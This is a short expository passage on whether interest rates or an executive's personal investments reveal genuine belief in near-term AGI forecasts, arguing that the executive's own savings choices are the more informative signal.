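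Hope and fear about AI both push interest rates up, so a government could not tell from a high rate whether investors believed the companies' promises or their warnings. It also could not use rates to judge whether an executive is sincere, because one person's beliefs barely affect the market. The executive's own finances would be more informative. Someone who publicly expects AGI within three years but puts most of their savings into 30-year bonds is acting as though they do not believe their own forecast.
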